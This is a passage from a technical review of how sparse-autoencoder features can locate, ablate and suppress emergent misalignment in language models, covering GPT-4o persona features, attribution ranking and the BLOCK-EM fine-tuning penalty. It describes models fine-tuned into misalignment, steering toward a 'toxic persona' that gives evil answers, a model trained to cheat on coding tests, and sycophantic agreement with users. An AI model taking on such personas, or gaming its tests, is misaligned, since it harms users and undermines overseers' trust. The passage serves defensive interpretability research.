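An SAE also makes a different kind of ablation possible. Let an activation contain 2 units of misalignment and 5 of bluntness:

x = 2w₁ + 5w₂ = (5, 4)

Its component along w₁ is 5, of which 2 comes from misalignment and 3 from bluntness. Projection removes all 5 and leaves (0, 4). Bluntness alone was (3, 4), so its squared length falls from 25 to 16. This 36% loss equals the squared cosine of the angle between bluntness and w₁.

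The alternative is to set the misalignment feature to zero, which means subtracting only what that feature contributes:

x′ = x − z₁d₁

Suppose the SAE has learned d₁ = w₁ and the encoder computes z₁ with the row (1, −0.75). This row is at right angles to w₂, so bluntness has no effect on z₁. For the activation (5, 4), z₁ = 5 − 0.75 × 4 = 2. Subtracting 2w₁ leaves (3, 4), which is the unchanged bluntness component.

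| Activation | After projecting out w₁ | After setting z₁ to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Both concepts, (5, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Bluntness only, (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Misalignment only, (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both columns use the same direction, so the whole difference comes from the operation. Projection measures how far the activation extends along w₁, whatever the cause, while the encoder estimates how much of that extent is due to misalignment. A researcher who projects out an SAE's decoder direction loses the benefit of the encoder's estimate and does the same 36% damage as if w₁ had come from any other source.

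SAEs have a weaker case against mean differences than against principal components. If misalignment is the only concept whose average differs between the two sets of answers, all other terms cancel and the mean difference points exactly along w₁, however much w₁ overlaps other directions. An SAE can improve on that direction only when other concepts differ too, as style did in the earlier example. Otherwise, its advantage comes from the encoder. A researcher could in principle get the same advantage by pairing the mean-difference direction with a separate readout that ignores bluntness, but would first have to know that bluntness needed protecting. An SAE could learn such a readout without labels.

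Setting z₁ to zero also has a drawback, because the result, (3, 4), still has a component of 3 along w₁, which later layers can use. This may do no harm, since a component of that size is normal for a blunt but harmless answer, but only projection is guaranteed to remove it.

Real encoders don't separate concepts as neatly as the example. With more concepts than dimensions, no encoder row can be at right angles to all the unwanted directions, so the SAE depends on thresholds and on most concepts being absent. Tied weights, used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), make separation harder because each encoder row must equal the feature's decoder direction. In the example, a tied encoder would compute z₁ as 5 plus a fixed bias. A bias of −3 would give the right answer only for the amount of bluntness in the example.

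An SAE also never reconstructs an activation perfectly. If the edited reconstruction replaces the activation, the model loses whatever part the SAE missed. Subtracting z₁d₁ from the original activation x keeps that part. Cunningham and colleagues also edited x directly, adding the change in each chosen feature's value multiplied by that feature's direction.

### Evidence that sparse features match concepts

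In an early comparison of SAE features with principal components, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters and scored how interpretable the features were. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote a description based on passages where the feature was active. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

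In the early layers of the residual stream, SAE features scored much higher than principal components, random directions and the model's own coordinates. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, SAE features scored about the same as directions from independent component analysis, and in the final layer they barely beat the alternatives. Individual scores were also modest. Among the first five features in one dictionary, a feature for legal terms scored 0.19 and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

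Their second experiment bears more directly on ablation. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and the researchers tried to change its answer by editing activations to match those for a sentence with a different name. Changing the output by a given amount took fewer and smaller edits with SAE features than with principal components. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty (α = 0) showed no such advantage. This suggests that sparsity made the features more precise, but the experiment covered only one simple task in a small model, and the researchers computed the principal components from general text instead of a contrast chosen for the task.

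The mathematical guarantees for SAEs are weaker than these results might suggest. If the concept directions are known and suitably spread out, methods from compressed sensing can recover any sparse combination of them exactly. But an SAE also has to learn the directions, and many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis in which the best solutions for an SAE matched the true concepts only under strict conditions on sparsity. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The fully trained SAEs did clearly better in tests of precise control over a task, which is the property that matters for ablation.

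### Does removing a feature spare everything else?

In the most relevant experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Marks and colleagues (2025) edited a classifier instead of a chatbot. They trained it to identify people's professions from text, using examples in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so it learned to rely on gender. They then identified the SAE features that affected its output, and a person reviewed these and set to zero those that seemed irrelevant to profession. In Pythia-70M, the person set 55 of 67 features to zero. On balanced test data, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Setting the same number of random features to zero made no difference.

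In Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, accuracy for the worst group reached only 50.0%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, that accuracy rose to 92.9%, almost the same as with training on balanced data (93.1%). The edit had therefore removed the misleading cue and preserved nearly all the information about profession. Ablating misalignment requires the same kind of selectivity. However, the experiment didn't compare the SAE with a mean-difference direction for gender, so it doesn't show that the SAE was necessary.

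*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) also found that SAEs allowed more selective removal of concepts than editing the base model did. One of its methods suppresses only the part of a unit's activity that characterizes the target concept. On a DeepSeek model, this method increased perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) less than the alternatives did on all but one dataset. Here too, the result depended on how the units were edited as well as on which units were used.

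Editing a feature the wrong way can cause damage even when the feature identifies a concept well. Shi and colleagues describe work on image generators in which multiplying SAE features by negative numbers erased a concept but left visible flaws in 43 to 61% of images, compared with 1 to 2% without editing. In one system, using the same features only to locate the concept, and then replacing the affected patches, reduced the share of flawed images from 57% to 16.3%. The features were adequate for locating the concept, and most of the damage came from forcing them to extreme values.

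### Will the dictionary contain a misalignment feature?

An SAE learns features that reduce its loss, and a misalignment feature may reduce it too little to be learned. If a dictionary omits a concept at right angles to all the others, the average error grows by the concept's frequency times its squared strength. A concept with strength 5 on one token in 10,000 adds 0.0025. A concept with strength 1 on one token in 100 adds 0.01, four times as much, so a dictionary with limited space would learn the second concept first, even if the first had more effect on the model's behaviour.

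SAEs share some of the weakness of principal components because squared error also rewards directions with high variance. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which one SAE used 593 features for a cluster around a high-variance direction, even though ablating that direction after the first token hardly changed the model's output. An SAE trained partly to preserve the model's output used two features for it.

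Bal (2026) looked for 83 concepts in a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. Only 7 had a feature whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.5 with a supervised classifier's direction, and one of those 7 had no effect on behaviour. The classifiers' directions may be imperfect, so the dictionary might contain some of the missing concepts in another form. Still, it would be risky to assume that a general-purpose dictionary has a feature for misalignment.

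A mean difference doesn't have this problem, because it is computed from labelled examples. Researchers who use SAEs use labels when they choose which features to ablate, but by then they can only select from the directions already in the dictionary. Makelov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this limit on the same name-completion task that Cunningham and colleagues used. They built a supervised dictionary from labelled averages and compared it with SAEs on three tests of causal control. SAEs trained on text from the task came close to the supervised dictionary, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. The general SAEs had been tuned less, which may explain part of the gap.

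Training an SAE on misaligned and aligned answers might therefore help. But in narrower training text, misalignment will appear more often with the same tone and topics, which makes it harder to separate from them using sparsity.

### Misalignment may occupy many features

The argument for isolation depends on misalignment being one concept with one direction. Wang and colleagues found several features in GPT-4o that they interpret as misaligned personas, and one of them, the toxic persona, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. If several features contribute, setting one to zero leaves the others in place, and ablating each additional feature increases the risk of collateral damage. A sparse autoencoder can also split a single concept into narrower features, or learn a specific feature that takes over part of a general one's role.

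*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some concepts don't correspond to single directions. Several models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B represented curved concepts like this with far more features than the curve had dimensions, and each feature responded to a small stretch of the curve. Ablating one such feature would remove only part of the concept, whereas ablating a subspace of a few dimensions could remove all of it.

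Nadaf's results suggest that a subspace might capture misalignment better than SAE features do. Eight shared directions captured 89 to 94% of the persona subspaces for medicine, finance, sports and code. A persona is also unlikely to be sparse within an answer, since it is present throughout. A feature for it would incur the sparsity penalty at every token, so training might leave the persona in the reconstruction error. However, Nadaf averaged over whole answers, which would hide any finer structure that an SAE might find.

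### Spillover between neighbouring features

Superposition may also explain why emergent misalignment happens. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) argue that when fine-tuning amplifies the features needed for a narrow task, it also amplifies features with nearby directions. If a harmful concept's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the narrow task's direction, training that moves activations along the task direction also moves them 60% as far along the harmful one. At the crowding minimum of 0.014, they would move 1.4% as far, so the effect would be noticeable only for features whose directions are close to the task's.

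If this account is right, data that causes misalignment should activate features closer to harmful ones than harmless data does. Shi and colleagues report this pattern in three sizes of Gemma 2, in Llama 3.1 8B and in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Minegishi and colleagues used it to filter a mixture of secure and insecure code. They removed the half closest to toxic features and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than from removing a random half and about the same as from filtering with a language model. Closeness to toxic features therefore gives some indication of which examples are harmful, but most of the misalignment remained after filtering.

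Nadaf's measurements of the first fine-tuning step fit less well. The first step on insecure code pushed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards misaligned answers, slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational request did. But the first step on harmless conversation was closer to the misalignment direction than either (a cosine of 0.0233, compared with 0.0192 for insecure code). The results don't directly contradict those of Minegishi and colleagues, because Nadaf compared changes to the weights and they compared feature directions. But they suggest that closeness alone doesn't determine which data cause misalignment.

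If spillover is the cause, either kind of ablation could work better. The narrow task and the harmful concept would have similar directions, so projecting out the harmful direction would damage the task, while setting the harmful feature to zero might spare it. But the harm could also be the interference itself. In the two-dimensional example, let w₂ be the narrow task instead of bluntness. Fine-tuning that adds 5w₂ = (3, 4) to an activation raises its component along the harmful direction w₁ from 0 to 3. A good encoder assigns all of this to the narrow task's feature and gives z₁ = 0. Setting z₁ to zero then changes nothing, and later layers that respond to w₁ still receive the 3, whereas projection would remove it. Wang and colleagues found persona features that become more active after harmful fine-tuning, so interference that encoders filter out is unlikely to be the whole explanation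 in GPT-4o.

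## How are misalignment features found among millions?

Steering shows whether a feature affects behaviour, but a large SAE has too many features to test them all this way. Wang and colleagues searched an SAE with 2.1 million features for those behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Steering with each feature and sampling just one answer to each of their 44 test prompts would have meant generating and grading more than 92 million answers. Researchers therefore shortlist features using a measurement that takes less compute, and steer only with those. The choice of measurement matters because a feature left off the shortlist is never tested by steering.

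### From 2.1 million features to ten

The dictionary came from GPT-4o's base model, the version that has learned to predict text but not yet to hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on the residual stream at the middle layer, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. It was a TopK SAE with k = 64, so each token activates about one feature in 33,000. They expected the representations that matter for generalization to form during pre-training, and they applied the same dictionary, unchanged, to chat models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The search had five steps:

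1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 prompts, and average each feature's activation over all tokens outside the system message.
2. Subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, rank the features by their increase, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000, at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
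4. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, from 0.05 to 0.75, and choose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Keep the ten features that control misalignment most strongly.
5. Interpret the ten from the passages that activate them and the words their directions promote.

Each increase was an average over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously bad advice and one on insecure code. Each feature's number is its position in the ranking, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest increase. The last column of the table gives each feature's position in a second ranking, which used the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 prompts.

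| Feature | Label | Rank on fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | 58 |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | 73 |
| 249 | Understatement | 322 |
| 269 | Scathing review | 316 |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | below 1,000 |
| 340 | "What not to do" | 795 |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction | 573 |
| 573 | First-person narrative | below 1,000 |

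None of the nine features whose activation increased most made the final ten. Steering with only the top 100 would have missed six of the ten. An increase in activation is therefore useful for narrowing down candidates, but its size is a poor measure of how much a feature matters.

The first round of steering used the same strength for every feature, so it may also have eliminated some useful ones. A feature that causes coherent misalignment at a strength of 0.2 but gibberish at 0.4 could have dropped out before anyone adjusted its strength.

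The second ranking tested whether the search would work for someone who didn't yet know what was wrong with the model. Wang and colleagues took 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset and ranked features by how much their activation increased on those examples. The four features that steer misalignment most strongly all stayed in the top 100. But the steering steps still need prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and a judge that recognises it. The team acknowledges that its case was easy because the problem was known and conspicuous and the fine-tuning run was brief.

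### The toxic persona feature

Of the ten features, the toxic persona feature was the most effective at making the original GPT-4o misaligned. When steered with this feature, the model answered like a comically evil character. When asked what religion it would design, it proposed one based on power over others, with ritual sacrifice to keep followers obedient.

Steering away from the same feature reduces misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI reports that it suppressed misalignment almost completely in the model trained on insecure code, but less completely in the one trained on bad legal advice.

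Different training data probably activate different combinations of features. Advice that was obviously bad tended to activate features for sarcasm and satire, while subtly bad advice tended to activate understatement. The features also affect different behaviours. On a broader set of 179 prompts, steering with the toxic persona feature (feature 10) led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with the sarcasm and satire feature did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any one feature, so ablating feature 10 alone would probably leave some kinds of misalignment in place.

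Several kinds of evidence support the label "toxic persona." In web text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. Wang and colleagues compared 15,000 jailbreaks with 15,000 ordinary instructions and separated out the jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. A random jailbreak of this type had a 96% chance of activating the feature more strongly than a random ordinary instruction, and a 93% chance of activating it more strongly than a random jailbreak of another type. This supports the view that the feature represents a character rather than harmful content in general.

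Fine-tuning on bad advice directly encourages the model to activate this character, because doing so lowers its loss. When the team steered the original model towards feature 10, without any training, its loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Ablating the feature during fine-tuning would remove this way of lowering the loss.

The feature can also be more active in a model that shows no misalignment on the standard test. Its activation rose when just 5% of the training data was malicious code or bad health advice, and in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests. Measured misalignment was 0% in all these cases. Wang and colleagues see the rise as a possible early warning.

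Models fine-tuned on human-written data sometimes gave misaligned answers with little activity in feature 10, so low activity in this feature doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. Those models were also becoming incoherent, and the team thinks the cause was probably different from emergent misalignment.

### Ranking features by attribution

A feature can become more active after fine-tuning without causing any harmful answers. To find the causes more directly, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) replaces the activation ranking with an estimate of what ablating each feature would do. The method also needs only one model, so it works without an earlier version for comparison.

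Take an answer and its loss L, which is lower the more probable the model finds the answer. If mean ablation along a feature's direction d raises L, the feature was making the answer more likely. Measuring the change exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million features. Attribution estimates it from the slope of the loss instead:

δ = −(g · d) ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of L with respect to a. The formula follows from a first-order Taylor expansion. Mean ablation changes the component along d by (ā − a) · d, and the slope of the loss along d is g · d. Their product approximates the change in loss. One backward pass gives g, which is the same for all features, so each feature then needs only two dot products.

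Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to a model trained to give inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For every feature, they averaged δ over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the aligned answer's value from the misaligned answer's, and averaged the differences over the pairs. The two answers in a pair share a prompt, so a is the same for both and the difference comes entirely from the gradients.

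An invented example at a single token shows what this ranking rewards:

| Feature | Component above its average | Slope, misaligned answer | Slope, aligned answer | Difference in δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Q | 10 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| R | 0 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

For feature P, δ is 0.20 for the misaligned answer and −0.08 for the aligned one. Ablating it would make the misaligned answer about 18% less likely and the aligned one about 8% more likely. Feature Q supports both answers equally, although it is the most active of the three and a ranking by activation might well put it first. Ablating feature R would change nothing because it is no more active than usual, although steering with it could have a strong effect.

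The top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. A second test, with 148 pairs of answers, gave the same result on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. This is good evidence that attribution makes a better shortlist, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered the models and graded new answers instead of relying on the attribution formula.

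The same feature came first in both tests. It is called "provocative" because steering with it produces aggressive and incendiary text. It also caused more misalignment and more unwanted agreement than any other feature tested. Steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted agreement by 40% (presumably percentage points, since the model showed no misalignment before steering).

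However, the provocative feature may be a poor target for ablation, because a feature can strongly influence misalignment without being specific to it. The web passages that activate this feature most are long political arguments, including ordinary commentary on policy and government. Ablating it might also weaken a model's ability to write or understand such text, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not test this.

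Attribution can also be badly wrong where the loss levels off, because it assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the current component and its average. The formula leaves out the SAE's encoder, so it estimates the effect of mean-ablating the decoder direction, not of setting the feature to zero. Without the encoder, the formula needs only a direction, so researchers could also use it to score a mean difference or a principal component on the same scale as an SAE feature.

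### Features that become less active

The features described so far are candidates for removal, but harmful fine-tuning also makes some features less active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupre la Tour used the same dictionary and looked at the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. He then steered the misaligned models towards each one to see whether restoring it would reduce misalignment.

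The feature with the largest fall was also the most effective. Steering towards it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while incoherence stayed below 1%. The other features that reduced misalignment all made the models less coherent.

OpenAI calls this feature the assistant persona. In web text it responds to instructional and explanatory writing. In conversations it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active feature in the dictionary. Steering a model towards it produces clear, neutral, practical advice, while steering away from it makes the model whimsical and abstract. Several of the other helpful features also relate to answering questions or giving advice.

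Restoring many of these features realigns a misaligned model, but suppressing them in the original model causes little misalignment. The toxic persona feature and similar ones can both cause misalignment and reverse it. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

Setting a single SAE feature to zero can remove a toxic persona but can't bring back an assistant persona that fine-tuning has suppressed, which complicates the case for this kind of ablation. The mean difference between the two models' activations combines both changes in one direction. Suppose the two personas lie at right angles, so that activations have coordinates (toxic, assistant). If the original model's average is (0, 4) and the fine-tuned model's is (3, 0), the mean difference is (3, −4), or (0.6, −0.8) at unit length.

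| Edit to the fine-tuned average | Result |
|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) |
| Set the toxic feature to zero | (0, 0) |
| Add 4 along the assistant direction | (3, 4) |
| Zero ablation of the mean difference | (1.92, 1.44) |
| Mean ablation of the mean difference, with the original average as reference | (0, 4) |

Only the last edit restores the original average, and individual activations would still differ. Zero ablation of the mean difference gives a mixture because the usual component along this direction is −3.2, not zero. The example shows how a direction that mixes two concepts could repair a model better than a cleaner direction for one of them. With SAE features, a researcher could get the same result by setting the toxic feature to zero and raising the assistant feature to its usual level.

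In GPT-4o, restoring the assistant persona was enough by itself, which corresponds to the result (3, 4) in the table. A strongly active assistant persona may be able to override a toxic one. In another experiment consistent with this, Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on correct health advice, and after 35 training steps only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature became less active but didn't return to its original level.

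### Open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, using published SAEs with 131,000 or 262,000 features. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and a second copy on good answers from the same field. They then ranked features by the difference between the two copies, which cancels out changes that come from training on the field itself. Wang and colleagues had compared each fine-tuned model with the original, which leaves those changes in.

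Even with this control, most of the 200 features with the largest increases seemed unrelated to alignment. They tracked prompt structure, conversation format or particular tokens, for example. The rest fell into the same groups in every model. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, safety warnings, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

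Vetter and colleagues read the automatically generated labels and chose about 30 features per model to steer with. Of these, 20% caused misalignment while keeping incoherence at or below 10%.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
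| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |

The strongest feature in Gemma 3 responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Steering with it caused 62.1% misalignment, compared with at most 35.0% from the harmful fine-tuning runs. It ranked only 87th, 92nd or 120th by increase, depending on the field. Across all four models, a feature's rank did not correlate with its effect when steered.

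Reading the labels improved the selection. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features per model from the same top 200. In Gemma 2, the random features produced an average misalignment rate of 0.06%, compared with 4.63% for the chosen ones. The averages were 0.06% and 2.22% in Llama, and 0.20% and 3.28% in Qwen. So a large increase in activation does little to identify a misalignment feature unless someone also examines what the feature responds to. The result therefore depends on the quality of the labels and the reader's judgement, and a feature with a misleading label would never be tested by steering.

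Testing features this way is also slow. Testing one feature at one strength took 40 to 90 minutes in the smaller models and three to five hours in Gemma 3. At three hours each, testing all 262,000 features in Gemma 3's dictionary at a single strength would take about 90 years of computing time.

The features that cause misalignment most strongly are not always the best at removing it. Steering away from the evil-assistant feature reduced misalignment in Gemma 3 from 35.0% to 5.4% after medical training and from 27.1% to 6.3% after security training, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% after legal training. A feature related to AI systems colonising planets gave more even results (4.2%, 7.1% and 8.8%). In Qwen and Gemma 2, the strongest causes of misalignment failed to realign the models across fields. Steering an aligned model shows that a feature can produce misalignment, but a particular fine-tuned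 model may be misaligned for other reasons.

Restoring suppressed protective features also reduced misalignment in models other than GPT-4o. In models trained on bad medical advice, restoring a feature for claims about the assistant's role reduced misalignment in Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%. Restoring a feature for safety warnings reduced it in Qwen from 20.7% to 2.5%, and restoring one for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it in Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.3%.

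These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Vetter and colleagues tried several strengths and report the lowest misalignment rate that met the coherence limit. They used the same eight questions to choose the strength and to measure the result. Each rate comes from 240 answers, so chance makes some strengths look better than they are. They also trained with only one random seed.

### The mean difference behind the rankings

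Vetter and colleagues took their SAEs for Llama and Qwen from Arditi and Chen (2025), who had earlier searched the same two models for misalignment features. Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and computed the mean difference between the fine-tuned and original model at the last token before the answer. They then ranked all 131,072 features by the cosine between their decoder directions and this mean difference, and examined the top 200.

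Ranking features by their increase in activation also depends on the mean difference, though less obviously. An activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e:

x = D z + c + e

Averaging this for each model and subtracting removes the constant c. If Δⱼ is the average increase in feature j, and Δe is the change in the average error, the mean difference between the models is

δ = Σⱼ Δⱼ dⱼ + Δe

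The increases that Wang and colleagues ranked are therefore the weights of the SAE features in a mean difference between two models' activations. The weighted features add up to that difference, except for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The two rankings can still disagree when features overlap. The dot product of feature k's direction with the mean difference is

dₖ · δ = Δₖ + Σ_{j≠k} Δⱼ (dⱼ · dₖ) + dₖ · Δe

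Suppose fine-tuning activates only a misalignment feature, and a bluntness feature has a cosine of 0.6 with it. The bluntness feature would rank low by increase in activation but near the top by cosine with the mean difference, which would also be 0.6. (In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.) Despite this difference between the rankings, three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment were also on Arditi and Chen's list. The strongest features seem robust to the choice of ranking, although both groups used the same SAEs.

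Both rankings miss a feature that becomes more active on half of the prompts and less active on the other half, because the changes cancel out. Principal components of the individual differences could detect such a change. Attribution depends less on the mean difference because it multiplies each activation by a gradient before averaging, but it still uses the same kind of labels as a mean difference between misaligned and aligned answers.

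In most of this research, SAE features and mean differences are therefore not independent alternatives. If ablating the selected features works, this may be partly due to the mean difference used to find them. The SAE's contribution is to divide that difference into parts, so that researchers can keep the parts that look harmless.

The SAE's training data affects which features can be found. Arditi and Chen trained several SAEs on the same layer of Llama and found that those trained on pre-training text yielded substantially fewer misalignment features than those trained on conversations. Wang and colleagues found misalignment features with an SAE trained only on pre-training text, but its dictionary was 16 times as large.

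### Steering evidence and ablation evidence

Almost all of the causal evidence for these features comes from steering. In their work on attribution, for example, Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked features using the formula for mean ablation but tested them by steering. Steering away from a feature can push its component below any value the model normally produces. If misalignment then disappears, the reason could be the loss of the feature's contribution or some new effect of the extreme value. Ablation would test only the first explanation.

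Arditi and Chen ablated ten misalignment features in each model by setting them to zero, at layer 11 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. Misalignment fell significantly and the answers stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained. Since they edited only one layer, later layers may have rebuilt part of what they removed, or other features may have contributed. They did not ablate the mean difference that had guided their selection, so the experiment can't show whether ablating features works better than ablating the mean difference itself.

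## What happens when these features are held down during fine-tuning?

Researchers can restrain the features during fine-tuning to make misalignment less likely to form, instead of steering or ablating them at inference once the model is already misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this in *BLOCK-EM* with 20 SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After one epoch (a single pass through the training data) of ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With the features held near their original levels, the rate fell as low as 2.8%, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. But misalignment returned with longer training, even though the 20 features stayed down.

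### Choosing the 20 features

The selection adapts the method of Wang and colleagues, who shortlisted features by their increase in activation and then tested them by steering. Ustaomeroglu and Qu first fine-tuned a copy of Llama on bad financial advice, to have a misaligned model for comparison. They used a published SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the output of layer 20 of 32, and the same 44 prompts as Wang and colleagues. The selection had three stages:

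1. Measure how much each feature's average activation differs between the original and the misaligned model. Keep the 250 features with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases.
2. Steer with each of the 500 at a fixed strength, in two tests. The induction test pushes the original model the way fine-tuning moved the feature, to see whether misalignment rises. The repair test pushes the misaligned model the opposite way, to see whether misalignment falls. Add the two effects together and keep the 40 best features from each group.
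3. Try a range of strengths for each remaining feature and find the strongest that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Discard any feature that has no effect in either one of the tests at that strength. Rank the rest by how much misalignment they repair, and keep the top 20.

The repair test makes sense for choosing features to suppress, because Vetter and colleagues found that the features that cause misalignment most strongly are not always the best at removing it. In practice, though, ranking features in stage 3 by the sum of induction and repair gave about the same results as ranking them by repair alone.

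### A penalty relative to the original model

During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model in training. Let zₖ be the activation of feature k in the model in training, and zₖ⁰ its activation in the frozen copy at the same token. The selected features form two groups: K⁺ contains those that became more active in the misaligned model, and K⁻ those that became less active. The penalty is

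L_block = Σ ReLU(zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ ReLU(zₖ⁰ − zₖ)²

where the first sum runs over K⁺ and the second over K⁻. Ustaomeroglu and Qu average this over the tokens of the training answers and add it to the usual loss:

total loss = task loss + λ L_block

The ReLU makes the penalty one-sided. It costs the model nothing to move a feature away from misalignment, or to leave it alone. Some invented values show how this differs from ablation:

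| Group | Original value | Value during fine-tuning | Penalty | Value after zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K⁺ | 2 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| K⁺ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K⁻ | 4 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| K⁻ | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation removes a feature's ordinary uses along with its harmful ones. The penalty allows the feature's original level at every token, so a feature that normally responds to political commentary can still do so. The difference is even larger for features in K⁻, because setting a protective feature to zero would add to the effect of the harmful fine-tuning. Mean ablation would avoid the zeros, but it gives a feature the same value at every token, while the penalty's reference value varies by token.

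The restraint is also soft. Suppose that raising a K⁺ feature by Δ above its original value lowers the task loss by gΔ. With the penalty, the total loss changes by −gΔ + λΔ², which is lowest at

Δ = g / (2λ)

So the feature still rises a little. If g stays the same, increasing λ from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the rise 100 times smaller but does not eliminate it.

Like setting a feature to zero, BLOCK-EM's penalty ignores any component along the feature's decoder direction that the encoder assigns to other features. BLOCK-EM's results may therefore not carry over to projecting out the same 20 directions.

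### Results on financial advice

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used low-rank fine-tuning to train models on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. They tested the models on 29 prompts from earlier work on emergent misalignment, none of which they had used to select features. Two open models judged each answer. An answer counted as misaligned if its severity was 4 or 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, and as incoherent if it was garbled, off-topic, or obviously absurd or sarcastic.

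At λ = 1,000, misalignment fell from 40% to 21% with almost no incoherence. At λ = 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Some of these incoherent answers may also be misaligned, because harmful fine-tuning often activates features for sarcasm, and a sarcastic answer with harmful content could be classified as incoherent. Even if all of them were misaligned, the total would be 14.8%, still well below 40%.

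Freezing the later layers avoided much of the incoherence. A penalty at layer 20 constrains only the weights up to that layer, so the later layers can still change in any way that lowers the loss. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed close to its no-penalty level even at λ = 50,000.

The models also learned the narrow task, giving incorrect advice at a high rate on financial questions they had not seen in training, even under a strong penalty. In Nadaf's experiment, by contrast, projecting out a persona subspace during fine-tuning removed both the bad advice and the general misalignment, so it was possible that giving bad advice requires a generally misaligned character. The BLOCK-EM result makes this less likely, at least for Llama. The penalty applied to the answers that taught the bad advice and stayed near zero throughout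 training, so the model learned the task while the 20 features hardly moved in the penalised direction.

Part of the contrast may come from measurement. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, unlike Nadaf, scored the narrow task with separate instructions that covered only how wrong the financial advice was.

### Transfer to other domains

The 20 features came from comparing two models, one of them trained on financial advice. To see whether the features were specific to finance, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised them while training on bad advice about health, careers, law, education and cars, and on code with security vulnerabilities. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average across the six domains, and incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points. Task adherence, the share of answers that show the trained bad behaviour, fell by a relative 4.14%, for example from 80% to about 77%.

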